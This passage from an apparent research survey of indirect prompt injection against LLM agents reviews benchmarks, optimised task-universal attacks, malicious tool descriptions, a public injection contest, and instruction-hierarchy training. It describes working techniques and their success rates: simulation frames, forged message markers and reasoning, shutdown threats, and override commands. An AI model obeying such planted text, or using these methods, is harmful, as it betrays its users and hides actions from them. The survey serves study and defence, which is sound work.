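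| Shapira and colleagues | A comment, as text or an image | The page and the likely kind of task, but not the agent's prompts or reasoning |
| Syros and colleagues | A comment, listing or other user content | The user's task and, while developing the attack, all traffic between the agent and its model |

Syros and colleagues point out that an attacker can develop the attack on a private copy of the agent, and then needs only an ordinary account to plant it. This is realistic for agents that anyone can install. However, the researchers tested each payload on the task they had developed it for, so the 44 attacks don't show what would happen when a user asks for something else.

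### Rates on newer models

All the agents discussed so far in this section used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have generally resisted fixed, handwritten payloads much better. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tests persuasion techniques on six models and reports an average attack success rate of 25%, ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or context could double the rate.

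In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested whether the older techniques still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban wrote payloads by hand from the descriptions in earlier papers, including WASP, TRAP and MUZZLE, and planted them on eight mock websites, such as a bank and a staff portal. In tasks with several steps, none of 140 attempts succeeded, which puts the true success rate below 2.6% with 95% confidence. The count excludes a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Each model had stopped early once on that task.

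The resistance seems to come from the models' training. In a separate set of 24 runs, Sonnet 4.6 obeyed none of the payloads even when its system prompt told it to follow any instructions or notices on the page.

These results don't show that the original attacks would fail. Saban's payloads only approximate the published ones, and only 40 of the attempts used versions modelled on specific papers. In 12 of those 40, the agent couldn't complete the user's task even without an attack.

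In a separate test of visual attacks, pop-ups succeeded against the models in 1 of 30 runs, and text placed within the page's own content succeeded in 5 of 20. Saban compares the pop-up result with the 86% that Zhang, Yu and Yang reported, but the comparison is rough because the pop-ups came from a different benchmark.

The same two models were much easier to hijack as coding agents. Saban gave them malicious "skill files", documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. The most effective file hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 runs and GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models mainly to resist injections in web pages. That may be so, but agents load skill files in order to follow them, so obeying one is less surprising than obeying a comment on a web page.

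Chen, Zhang and colleagues published the newest figures in *BrowseSafe++* in October 2026. They built their benchmark from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites, and rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. They kept only pages where the injection was still present in the HTML, accessibility tree, screenshot and a plain-text version, so the rates leave out payloads that would be lost in conversion.

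For 1,024 tasks, they first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, a language model revised it using feedback on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last two columns separate revised attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message.

| Agent's model | Unchanged | After revision | Revised, answer only | Revised, change in an application |
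|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 81% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 79% | 86% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 93% | 97% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 94% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95% | 97% | 90% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95% | 97% | 91% |

The rates for unchanged payloads are closer to what a blind attacker could expect, but they are a poor guide to which model is safer against an attacker who can revise a payload after watching it fail. Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same rate at first, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, and Sonnet 5 looked worse than GPT-5.5 until the revisions began.

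Distorting an answer was much easier than causing an action for the two most resistant models. This resembles the gap in WASP, but these agents are more capable, so incompetence is a less likely explanation. They may be more careful about actions than about what they tell the user, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

The measured success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. In another test, Chen and colleagues had a model judge whether the agent's answer or tool calls had followed the unchanged injection, without checking whether the attacker's goal had been met. By that standard, Sonnet 5 followed the injection on at least 19.7% of pages, about ten times its rate for unchanged injections in the table. Sonnet 5 had correctly identified all of these pages as containing an attack when asked separately.

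## 2024 to 2026: payloads optimised over many tasks at once

In *BrowseSafe++*, each revision of an injection used feedback from an agent doing one particular task. An attacker who posts a comment for unknown readers doesn't get that feedback. They can instead test injections in advance on a range of tasks that users might set, keep the text that works on most of them, and hope that it also works on tasks they didn't test. Such a text is called task-universal.

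### One task or a sample of tasks

Hofer and colleagues describe both kinds of attack as a search for the text most likely to produce the output the attacker wants. An attacker who knows the task looks for

x* = argmaxₓ P(y | C(c, x))

Here x is the attacker's text, which sits inside untrusted content such as the body of an email, and c is the rest of the agent's input, including the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. The output the attacker wants is y, for instance a reply agreeing to send a message, and P is the probability that the model produces it. The argmax is the x that makes the expression after it as large as possible.

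An attacker who doesn't know the task collects k examples, each with its own context cᵢ and wanted output yᵢ, and looks for one text that does well on all of them together:

x* = argmaxₓ [ P(y₁ | C(c₁, x)) + … + P(yₖ | C(cₖ, x)) ]

A phrase about tomorrow's meetings may help only with the calendar tasks in the sample, while a phrase that suits any task can raise the score on all of them. But a high total score doesn't guarantee that a text works on many tasks. One that always works on five tasks out of ten and never on the others scores the same as one that works half the time on all ten. Because the search picks the text that suits the sample, the text's success rate there overstates how well it would work for an attacker who doesn't know the task. Researchers therefore measure success on tasks left out of the search.

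*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) applies the first formula, optimising a separate text for each pair of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo. GPT-5-nano carried out the attacker's goal in 11.5% of cases, against 1.6% for the best of six handwritten templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 58.0% of cases, against 23.6% for the best template. GPT-5-nano also completed more of the users' tasks under this attack than without one (90% against 80%), because the search rewarded texts that left the user's task intact.

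But to optimise a text this way, the attacker must run the agent on the actual task and see whether the attack worked. For attackers who can't do this, the same paper proposes preparing texts in advance on stand-in tasks and models.

### Neural Exec: a trigger for any prompt

*Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, March 2024) is an early version of the second approach and predates AgentDojo. It assumes an attacker who knows neither the application's task nor how it assembles its prompt, but who knows which open model the application uses and has that model's weights.

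The researchers split an injection into two parts, the payload and the execution trigger. They use "payload" only for the instruction the attacker wants carried out. The execution trigger is the text around the payload that makes the model treat it as an instruction, such as a command to ignore what came before. They call a trigger universal if, for every prompt and every payload, the model responds as though it had received the payload alone. Nobody can test every prompt, so they searched for a trigger that raised the average probability of the right response over a large and varied sample. The sample drew on about a million possible prompts, covering jobs such as translation and question answering, and about 50,000 instructions.

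Each trigger was then tested on 100 new prompts and payloads. Across four open models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the triggers succeeded 91% of the time on average, at least twice as often as the best of 12 handwritten ones. These successes include cases in which the model did both the application's task and the attacker's. The success rate applies only once the injected text has reached the model. In a separate simulation of a document search system with a common default setting, the search returned the complete text about 80% of the time, but the attacker had surrounded it with material on the user's topic.

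The triggers look like scraps of broken code mixed with random words. Pasquini and colleagues noticed recurring patterns, such as symbols that close a block of code and near-copies of the labels that mark an instruction. They suggest that the model treats these patterns as signs that the earlier text has ended. Two searches that differed only in their random starting point produced triggers that shared just 5% of their tokens, so a blocklist of known triggers would be a weak defence.

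This was good evidence that one text can interrupt many unknown tasks, but the tasks were all text processing. The attack only had to make the model write the answer the attacker wanted, whereas an attack on an agent has to make it call the right tool with the right arguments.

### AgentVigil: templates scored for breadth

A year later, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, applied the idea to agents with tools. Their system starts from a collection of known injection templates, has a language model write variations, and scores each one on a sample of pairs of user task and attacker goal:

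score = (successful pairs ÷ pairs tried) + C × (newly broken pairs ÷ pairs tried)

A newly broken pair is one on which no earlier template had worked, and the constant C sets how much these pairs count. The second term addresses the weakness of a plain sum by rewarding a template that works on a few tasks where earlier ones failed, even if its overall success rate is ordinary.

The researchers randomly split a set of AgentDojo pairs into 142 for the search and 173 for testing. They ran the search against OpenAI's o3-mini, then tested the five best templates on four models. The table compares these templates with AgentDojo's handwritten attacks.

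| Model | Handwritten, unseen pairs | AgentVigil, pairs used in the search | AgentVigil, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 34% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 3% | 4% |

Attack success fell by at most six points on unseen pairs, but by more than 45 points from o3-mini to GPT-4o. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the optimised templates did worse than the handwritten ones.

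The 65% overstates what one blind attempt would achieve, for three reasons. A pair counted as broken if any of the five templates worked on it. The random split was by pair, so a user task in the test set could also have appeared in the search with a different attacker goal. And the starting templates had slots for the model's name and the user's task. An attacker who doesn't know the user's task can't use a template that states it, so the result mainly shows that the wording carried over.

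Templates transferred between models more easily on a benchmark for web agents. Templates found by searching against GPT-4o succeeded on 67% of unseen tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the search had not used, compared with 50% for handwritten attacks. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handwritten attacks again did better, succeeding on 51% of tasks compared with 42% for the templates. Wang and colleagues suspect that Claude is more vulnerable to simple wording.

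### Hofer and colleagues: 80 pairs and three models

In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues published a more careful comparison of texts optimised for one task with texts optimised for many. They chose 80 pairs, combining five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of AgentDojo's four environments. The search for task-universal attacks used only 18 pairs from Workspace, Banking and Slack, leaving Travel to test the attacks in an unfamiliar environment.

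The targets were two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, and GPT-5. The researchers used two search methods that other people had developed for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content its developer has forbidden:

- GCG is gradient-based. It needs the model's weights, which it uses to estimate which changes to individual tokens would make the wanted output more likely.
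- TAP is query-based. A second language model proposes injections in ordinary language and revises them according to how the agent responds.

The search was run four times for each pair or universal set, and every resulting text was tried six times. AgentDojo's own check determined whether each attempt succeeded.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based, one task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
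| Query-based, task-universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| Gradient-based, one task | 23.0% | below 1% (transferred) |
| Gradient-based, task-universal | 24.1% | below 1% (transferred) |

GPT-5's weights aren't public, so the last two figures in its column come from texts optimised on the open models. Gemma3-4B resisted the gradient-based attacks better than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer ordinary tasks, which may partly explain the difference. The researchers couldn't run the query-based attack on Gemma3-4B for technical reasons.

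With either method, a text fitted to many tasks worked as well as one fitted to the task at hand. Hofer and colleagues suggest that searching over several tasks keeps the search from settling on wording that looks good for only one of them. A query-based search took about 0.6 hours for one pair and 2.4 hours for a universal text, so running one search for each of the 80 pairs would take about 48 hours.

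The task-universal rate depended heavily on which model wrote the injections. GPT-5 wrote the ones in the table. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them, the task-universal rate on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, while the one-task rate fell only from 44.6% to 36.6%. The task-universal rate against GPT-5 fell to 0.4%. A text that works across many tasks seems to be harder to write, and an attacker who did not know the task needed a strong model to match the one-task rate.

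### Few successes spread over many tasks

In Hofer and colleagues' query-based attacks on GPT-5, the universal texts and the one-task texts had almost equal average success rates. But the universal texts broke 30% of the pairs at least once over the four search runs, while the one-task texts broke about 14%.

Four independent tries that each succeed 4.7% of the time should break at most about 19% of pairs, so the 30% presumably counts all six trials of each text, or 24 trials per pair. If so, the universal texts broke about 24 of the 80 pairs and succeeded in roughly 4 of 24 trials on each. The one-task texts broke about 11 pairs and succeeded in roughly 8 of 24 trials on each.

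The first pattern, in which many tasks carry some risk, is better for a blind attacker, who can't choose the agent's task. The advantage is greater when the agent reads the text repeatedly. But an attacker who plants a single text succeeds at the average rate, about 1 in 21.

### What happened in the travel environment

The universal search had used some of the 80 pairs, so the averages mix tasks from the search with new ones. Hofer and colleagues also report the results separately by how much of each pair the search had used.

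On Qwen3-4B, the query-based universal attack did nearly as well in Travel as on the pairs used to develop it. On GPT-5, it did at least as well on new combinations from the three familiar environments, but never succeeded in Travel. The researchers conclude that the text had been fitted to the kinds of environment in the sample, not to the individual tasks.

Travel was the only environment left out, so the result may instead mean that Travel is harder. A plain instruction with no optimisation almost never worked there, even on Qwen3-4B, although it succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack. Leaving out each environment in turn would help to separate the effect of an unfamiliar setting from that of a difficult one. Still, the 0% success rate, when every other part of the test produced some successes, is a reason not to assume that a task-universal text works in every setting.

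The gradient-based texts transferred less well between models than between tasks. Texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B were tested unchanged on seven other models, with 20 pairs. They succeeded 22–36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, for the universal version on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test covered only gradient-based texts, which are mostly strings of unrelated tokens. Readable injections might transfer better, since they rely less on one model's peculiarities.

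### Commands that claim authority, and requests that fit the task

Hofer and colleagues read the successful query-based injections and found two strategies. The first, which they call coercive, is to tell the agent to drop its work. The text might be written as an administrator's alert, a system override or a notice that the earlier context has ended. A generic text of this kind often succeeded on the first attempt against Qwen3-4B. Like the override commands of 2022, it does not refer to anything in the user's task, which probably explains why the universal texts worked in Travel on that model.

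GPT-5 usually ignored such commands and carried on. The attacks that succeeded on it were what the researchers call exploitative, meaning that they took advantage of the agent's effort to complete the user's task. In one example, the user wanted the agent to deal with a bill, and the injection looked like the bill's payment instructions. GPT-5 remarked that the account number didn't look standard and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. In another, the user wanted the agent to create a calendar event, and the injection made deleting a certain file look like a step towards that by claiming that the calendar would stay locked until the file was gone.

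The polite message that did so well on AgentDojo in 2024 also avoided contradicting the user, but it asked for something unrelated to the task. The GPT-5 examples fit the user's task much more closely, which makes them harder to write without knowing the task. Both GPT-5 examples seem to rely on details of a particular case, such as the bill or the numbered file, so they explain the one-task successes better than the universal ones. They don't show what wording allowed one text to break 30% of the pairs.

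GPT-5 also often asked the user for more details before acting, even when the injection told it not to ask questions. This happened to protect it, because an attacker who has only planted text in advance can't answer.

These figures may understate what the search could find with a better judge. GPT-5-mini, which judged each attempt during the search, often mistook failures for successes. Only 29% of the attacks it approved against GPT-5 had worked, so the search must have spent much of its effort on texts that did nothing.

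### QueryIPI: a planted tool description

The injections described so far sit in content that the agent might not open. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, first published in October 2025) puts them in a tool's description instead. Coding agents can connect to tools written by outsiders. Once someone has added a malicious tool, the model reads its description whatever the user asks, even if the agent never calls the tool. The attacker's difficulty is instead getting the tool installed.

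The attacker wanted the agent to run a harmful command with its own command-line tool. As in the second formula, the search looked for the description with the highest total score over a small training set of user queries. Xie and colleagues then tested each description on queries from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, with ten queries for each of ten commands.

The researchers built simulated versions of five coding agents (Cursor, Windsurf, Cline, Copilot and Trae) from the products' leaked internal prompts, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model. In the main test, the attacker knows the agent's internal prompt, including the tool definitions, and can watch the agent's responses while developing the description.

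| Test | Training queries | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents, internal prompt known | 2 | 70% |
| Simulated agents, internal prompt known | 4 | 82% |
| Simulated agents, internal prompt known | 8 | 87% |
| Simulated agents, similar published prompt known | 2 | 71% |
| Simulated agents, internal prompt unknown | 2 | 20% |
| Real products | 8 | 50% |
| Simulated agents running on three other models | 8 | 26% |

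The January 2026 revision of the paper keeps the 70%, 82% and 87% figures. A handwritten description averaged 50% on the same simulated agents and 2% on the real products.

Eight example queries were enough to produce a text that worked on most new ones, probably because the attack doesn't depend on what the query asks. The planted description presents the command as something the agent should do before or in addition to the user's request, and it imitates the style of the agent's genuine tools. Xie and colleagues scored only the agent's first response, so the test doesn't show how well the attack works after an agent has been working on a project for an hour.

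The result was much less robust to a change of model. The descriptions developed with Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded 40% of the time on average with GPT-5, 21% with Grok-4 and 16% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates also varied widely between products. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on the simulated Cline but never on Copilot, where it had succeeded 85% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers think this is because Copilot's prompt runs all the tool descriptions together in a single line, which different models may interpret differently.

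### Not knowing the task and not knowing the tools

Most of this work assumes only that the attacker is task-blind, meaning that they don't know what the user will ask. A task-blind attacker may still know which tools the agent has and how it is set up, in which case they are not tool-blind.

| Attacker | User's task | Tools and standing instructions | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Unknown | Instructions unknown, no tools involved | Known, with its weights |
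| Wang and colleagues | Pair not used in the search, but templates may state the task | Not given, but the attacker can use the agent as a customer would | Known for o3-mini only |
| Hofer and colleagues, task-universal | Unknown | Known | Known, except in the transfer tests |
| Xie and colleagues, main test | Unknown | Known | Known |

An attacker can make up for not knowing the user's task more easily than for not knowing the agent's tools. It is fairly easy to guess what people ask an email assistant to do, so the attacker can write a sample of tasks. But to test a text on those tasks, they need an agent to run them on, and every context cᵢ in the second formula contains tool definitions as well as a request. The attacker can supply these definitions if the target is a product that anyone can install or one whose internal prompt has leaked, but can't easily do so for an assistant that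 a company has built for its own staff.

An attacker could in principle include many sets of tools in the sample, hoping the text would then work with tools outside it. Hofer and colleagues did this to a small extent, taking their training pairs from three environments and testing on a fourth, Travel. The test favoured the attacker because each goal was still written for Travel, and only the wording around it was new to that environment. Even so, the attack that worked in Travel on Qwen3-4B failed there on GPT-5.

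*QueryIPI* comes closest to measuring how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the agent's tools. Without the agent's internal prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 70% to 20%. It still worked 61% of the time on the simulated Cline, but 1% on Trae and never on Windsurf. The internal prompt contains both the tool definitions and the rules about when the agent must ask for approval, which the search used to word its requests. None of these studies withheld the tool definitions alone, so it's unclear how much of the 50-point drop came from not knowing the tools.

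## 2025 to 2026: generic wording against frontier models

The searches described so far used software to write and test the text. People wrote and tested it themselves in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public contest that Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

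The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for computer-use agents. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's answer kept the user from noticing.

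Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest to hijack, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest, at 8.5%. Contestants hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results (the other four were from a pilot round), and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

These rates would be higher without the requirement to hide the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough to count in about half of those. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took it in only 1–3% of attempts, and Opus 4.5 hid it well enough in about a quarter of its cases.

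### What "upper bound" means here

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants saw the conversation and knew the exact tool call to aim for. Contestants could also see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging.

The bound applies to the attacker's access, but less clearly to the quality of the text, because the rates average over everything people tried, including beginners' attempts and early drafts. When the organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, they succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. An attacker who starts with text that has already worked somewhere can therefore do much better than the contest average.

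The contest results, unlike the AgentDojo results of 2024, did not show that more capable models are easier to hijack. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was slightly negative (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same science score, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training matters more than the model's general ability.

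### One template in 21 scenarios

The organisers also looked for wording that people had reused with only small changes. They converted the successful attacks into vectors that represent their meaning, linked those that were very similar, and kept groups that covered at least three scenarios.

| What the template does | Successful attacks | Scenarios | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the conversation is a simulation and supplies a fake control panel for it | 63 | 21 | 9 |
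| Opens with harmless content, such as a job application, then gives commands | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Uses lines and symbols to present rules that outrank the existing ones | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the agent's guidelines | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Assigns the agent a fake "alignment" mode that changes how it reads rules | 6 | 5 | 5 |

None of these depends on the user's request. The simulation story fits a shopping assistant as well as a coding agent, because it tells the agent that everything else it has read is part of the simulation. It is a broader version of the 2023 payloads that told Bing Chat its usual assistant had broken down.

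This is good evidence that a generic frame can work across many tasks and models, but the attacks weren't blind. One person wrote all 63, knew the target action in each scenario and could see each result. The instruction inside the frame still had to name the harmful action for that scenario. The count also includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the template failed.

### How the wordings ranked

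Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in every attempt and checked the final list of 27 by hand. The table gives the success rates for 12 of them. The overall success rate across all attempts was 3.2%.

| Wording | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Forges the agent's own reasoning | 4.3% |
| Tells the agent not to think critically or consider safety | 4.1% |
| Promises a reward or threatens a punishment | 4.0% |
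| Forges the markers that separate one message from the next | 4.0% |
| Presents the task as a simulation, game or fiction | 3.7% |
| Imitates a system prompt | 3.6% |
| Commands the agent to override its rules | 3.4% |
| Impersonates the user or someone in authority | 3.4% |
| Claims urgency | 3.3% |
| Gives an instruction that depends on a condition | 3.2% |
| Claims that the action is needed for the user's goal | 3.1% |
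| Appeals to emotion | 1.6% |

Threats were mostly about scores and shutdown. One example told the agent that it would lose points and be terminated if it kept following its earlier instructions. The organisers note that such threats have been known for years and still work.

The order of the table matters less than how close the rates are. Apart from three strategies that did clearly worse, all the rates were between 3.0% and 4.3%. Attempts combined four strategies on average, so the rates don't show how much any one strategy contributed. Differences in attackers' skill also make the rates harder to interpret. The 50 most active people made about 88% of the attempts, and a wording may rank highly because skilled attackers preferred it.

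Forged reasoning was among the top three wordings for the OpenAI models, for the Claude models and for the open-weight models as a group. But the organisers had turned off reasoning in most models for the contest, and they don't know whether forged reasoning works as well when the models' own reasoning is on. The best wordings for tool-calling, coding and computer-use agents hardly overlapped, so an attacker who doesn't know what kind of agent will read the text can't rely on the top-ranked wordings.

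### Attacks that beat the strongest models

In the reruns, the 44 attacks taken from successes against Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked 25–64% of the time on the weaker models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks strong enough to get past good safety training exploit a weakness that all the models share, while simple tricks also work on weaker models. Differences in how easy the scenarios were could explain part of the pattern. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 scenarios, and those may have been the easiest to attack for every model. Contestants could also adapt wording that had worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks look more transferable than they are.

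An attacker can infer very little about an unknown model from success against a weak one. Results can also change a good deal with a newer version of a model. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest.

### The payloads of 2024, tried again

Contestants could write whatever they liked, so the Arena doesn't show how the standard payloads from the earlier benchmarks would perform now. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) reran several of those payloads in August 2026 on a newer version of AgentDojo with 949 cases. The four models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so they are newer than those in the original AgentDojo tests but well behind the strongest models of 2026. The table shows attack success rates with no defence.

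| Model | Bare instruction | Command to ignore previous instructions | "Important message" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.1% | 3.0% | 37.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.5% | 4.0% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | 3.0% | 41.8% |

On three of the four models, adding the override command to a bare instruction changed the success rate by no more than about a point. The polite message in the user's name, which had done so well against GPT-4o in 2024, still worked between a fifth and two fifths of the time. These averages understate how well it works in some environments, because Workspace supplies 560 of the 949 cases and payloads of this type do worst there.

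Lee and colleagues also measured how much it helps the attack to tell the agent that it can go back to the user's task, which earlier comparisons of this message had left open. Adding this to the bare instruction, along with an instruction to do the attacker's task first, raised the success rate from 2.7–3.9% to 16.9–25.3%, depending on the model.

The addition also helped hide the attack. An agent that did the attacker's task last tended to report it, because its final answer described whatever it had just done. Among 2,087 successful attacks with the older payloads, the agent had gone back to the user's task in about 68% of the cases where the answer showed no trace of the attack. In about 71% of the cases that the user could have noticed, the agent had stopped right after the attacker's task.

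The payload used by Lee and colleagues includes the user's name, which the system prompt contains, although they say their attacker can't see that prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, removing the payload's opening, which claims to come from the user, lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 21.9%. An attacker who couldn't see the system prompt would succeed somewhat less often than the full payload did.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

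The usual explanation for why plain override commands fail is that developers now train models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's ranking puts system messages first, followed by developer instructions, user requests and tool results. Under this ranking, an agent should not obey an instruction on a web page to ignore the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a narrowing set of acceptable responses. Let B₀ be every response the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, taking the sources in order of rank. Then

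Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't.

If a developer tells the model to tutor a student without giving away answers, and the student asks for the answer, the model can't satisfy both. It follows the developer's instruction and offers a hint instead.

The training data consist of simple conflicts of this kind. Each has a high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "yes" or "no", and a program that checks whether the model obeyed it. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the first one disobey, tests it, and revises it based on the result. Because the check is simple, a failure probably means the model followed the wrong source rather than found the task hard.

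Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Averaged over 16 tests, the trained model followed the higher-ranking instruction in 94.1% of cases, up from 84.1% before training. Against people who revised their attacks as they went, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also got the top score on OpenAI's internal test of fixed prompt injections. That test includes attacks like one demonstrated on an older version of OpenAI's Atlas browser, according to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). People liked the trained model's ordinary answers slightly less than the original's.

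The rule works well against an override command, because obeying the command means abandoning the user's task. It works much less well against the "Important message". An agent can send the attacker's email and still finish the user's summary, so the two requests don't conflict and the formula as written allows both. In its announcement, OpenAI goes further and says the model should ignore malicious instructions in tool results altogether. But the model then has to judge which requests are malicious, and a ranking of sources doesn't help it do so. This may be why the polite message has outlasted the override command.

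### Does the ranking explain the resistance?

The before-and-after comparison on GPT-5 Mini is the best evidence that training makes models less likely to obey text from tools, since only the training changed. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that this can happen without developers intending it, because models in ordinary training conversations obey system and user messages far more often than text from tools, and the models trained on those conversations pick up the same habit.

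*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, May 2026) provides further support. It tested 13 models with one generic payload, a claim that a tool will produce corrupted output unless the agent first completes a certain step, and that this step is part of the user's request. The researchers put the same text either in the tool's output or in the tool's description, which the agent reads before it starts work. The rates below are averages over AgentDojo's four environments for six of the models.

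| Model | In the tool's output | In the tool's description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |

GPT-5.4 never obeyed the injected text in the 403 cases where it appeared in a tool's output, but obeyed the same words almost a third of the time when they appeared in a tool's description. Position should have mattered less if the model had only learned to recognise a suspicious phrase. OpenAI's interface puts tool descriptions into the system message, which has the highest rank. This is what we would expect if the model gives more weight to higher-ranked messages.

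But the older OpenAI models did the opposite with the same arrangement of messages. OpenAI had already promoted the ranking as a protection when it released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024. Willison (2024) reported that Johann Rehberger had tested it and found that it made little difference to common injections. The ranking may have been weak at first, and GPT-4o-mini still obeyed text in tool outputs 40% of the time in 2026.

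Whichever explanation is right, a test that covers only one position can mislead. Moving the payload reversed which model was safer in 35 of the 78 pairs. Sakib and colleagues used one main payload, however, and in a small replication outside AgentDojo, Llama-3.3-70B was instead more vulnerable through descriptions than through outputs.

Forging the source of a message is another way to test the explanation. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) wrapped an ordinary payload in the special markers that indicate where a system or user message begins. The attacker doesn't see the user's request. On AgentDojo, excluding the Workspace environment, this raised the average attack success rate over six open-weight models from 5.2% to 32.1%. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4%. The markers add no argument to the payload, so the increase suggests that models do give more authority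 to text that appears to come from a higher-ranking source.

It also shows that the ranking gives little protection if an attacker can fake the source. Lee and colleagues got a smaller effect when they repeated the attack on all four environments (17.1% on Qwen3-235B, compared with 54.8% in the original). An application could also remove such markers from web pages before the model reads them.

Ye and colleagues think that the style of the text matters more than the labels, because changing the real labels barely affected how a model appeared to classify text that sounded like its own reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of forged markers. Perhaps the model relies on style when it gives a strong clue about the source, and on markers when it doesn't. In either case, the model infers the source from features that an attacker can imitate.

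Some of the resistance to old payloads seems to depend on what the text says rather than where it came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AdapTools*, read the reasoning of models that had refused injected instructions. The models often described the instruction as a security risk, a distraction, or unrelated to what the user wanted. A model could make these judgments without knowing the text's source.

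Sakib and colleagues found similar evidence in a smaller test on models that were vulnerable to injection through tool descriptions. The full payload succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing its claim to override earlier instructions raised this to 58.3%, and removing its urgent wording instead raised it to 51.7%. The payload came from the same source each time, so the commanding tone must have made some of the models less likely to comply. InjecAgent's override line had the same effect on Claude-2 in 2024.

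The most likely explanation is therefore a mix of two effects. Training on the instruction hierarchy makes models less willing to obey tool results, and familiarity with famous attacks makes them suspicious of certain phrases. Neither gives a model a reliable way to tell who wrote a piece of text. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed lower-ranking instructions despite their training.

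### Does a payload have to fit the task?

If models refuse instructions because they are unrelated to the user's request, a payload written without knowing that request should be at a disadvantage. The models in the *AdapTools* study resisted attacks better when they reasoned before acting, which gave them a chance to compare the instruction with the request. A combined attack using several older generic wordings hijacked Qwen3-8B in 19.4% of cases with reasoning and 26.1% without.

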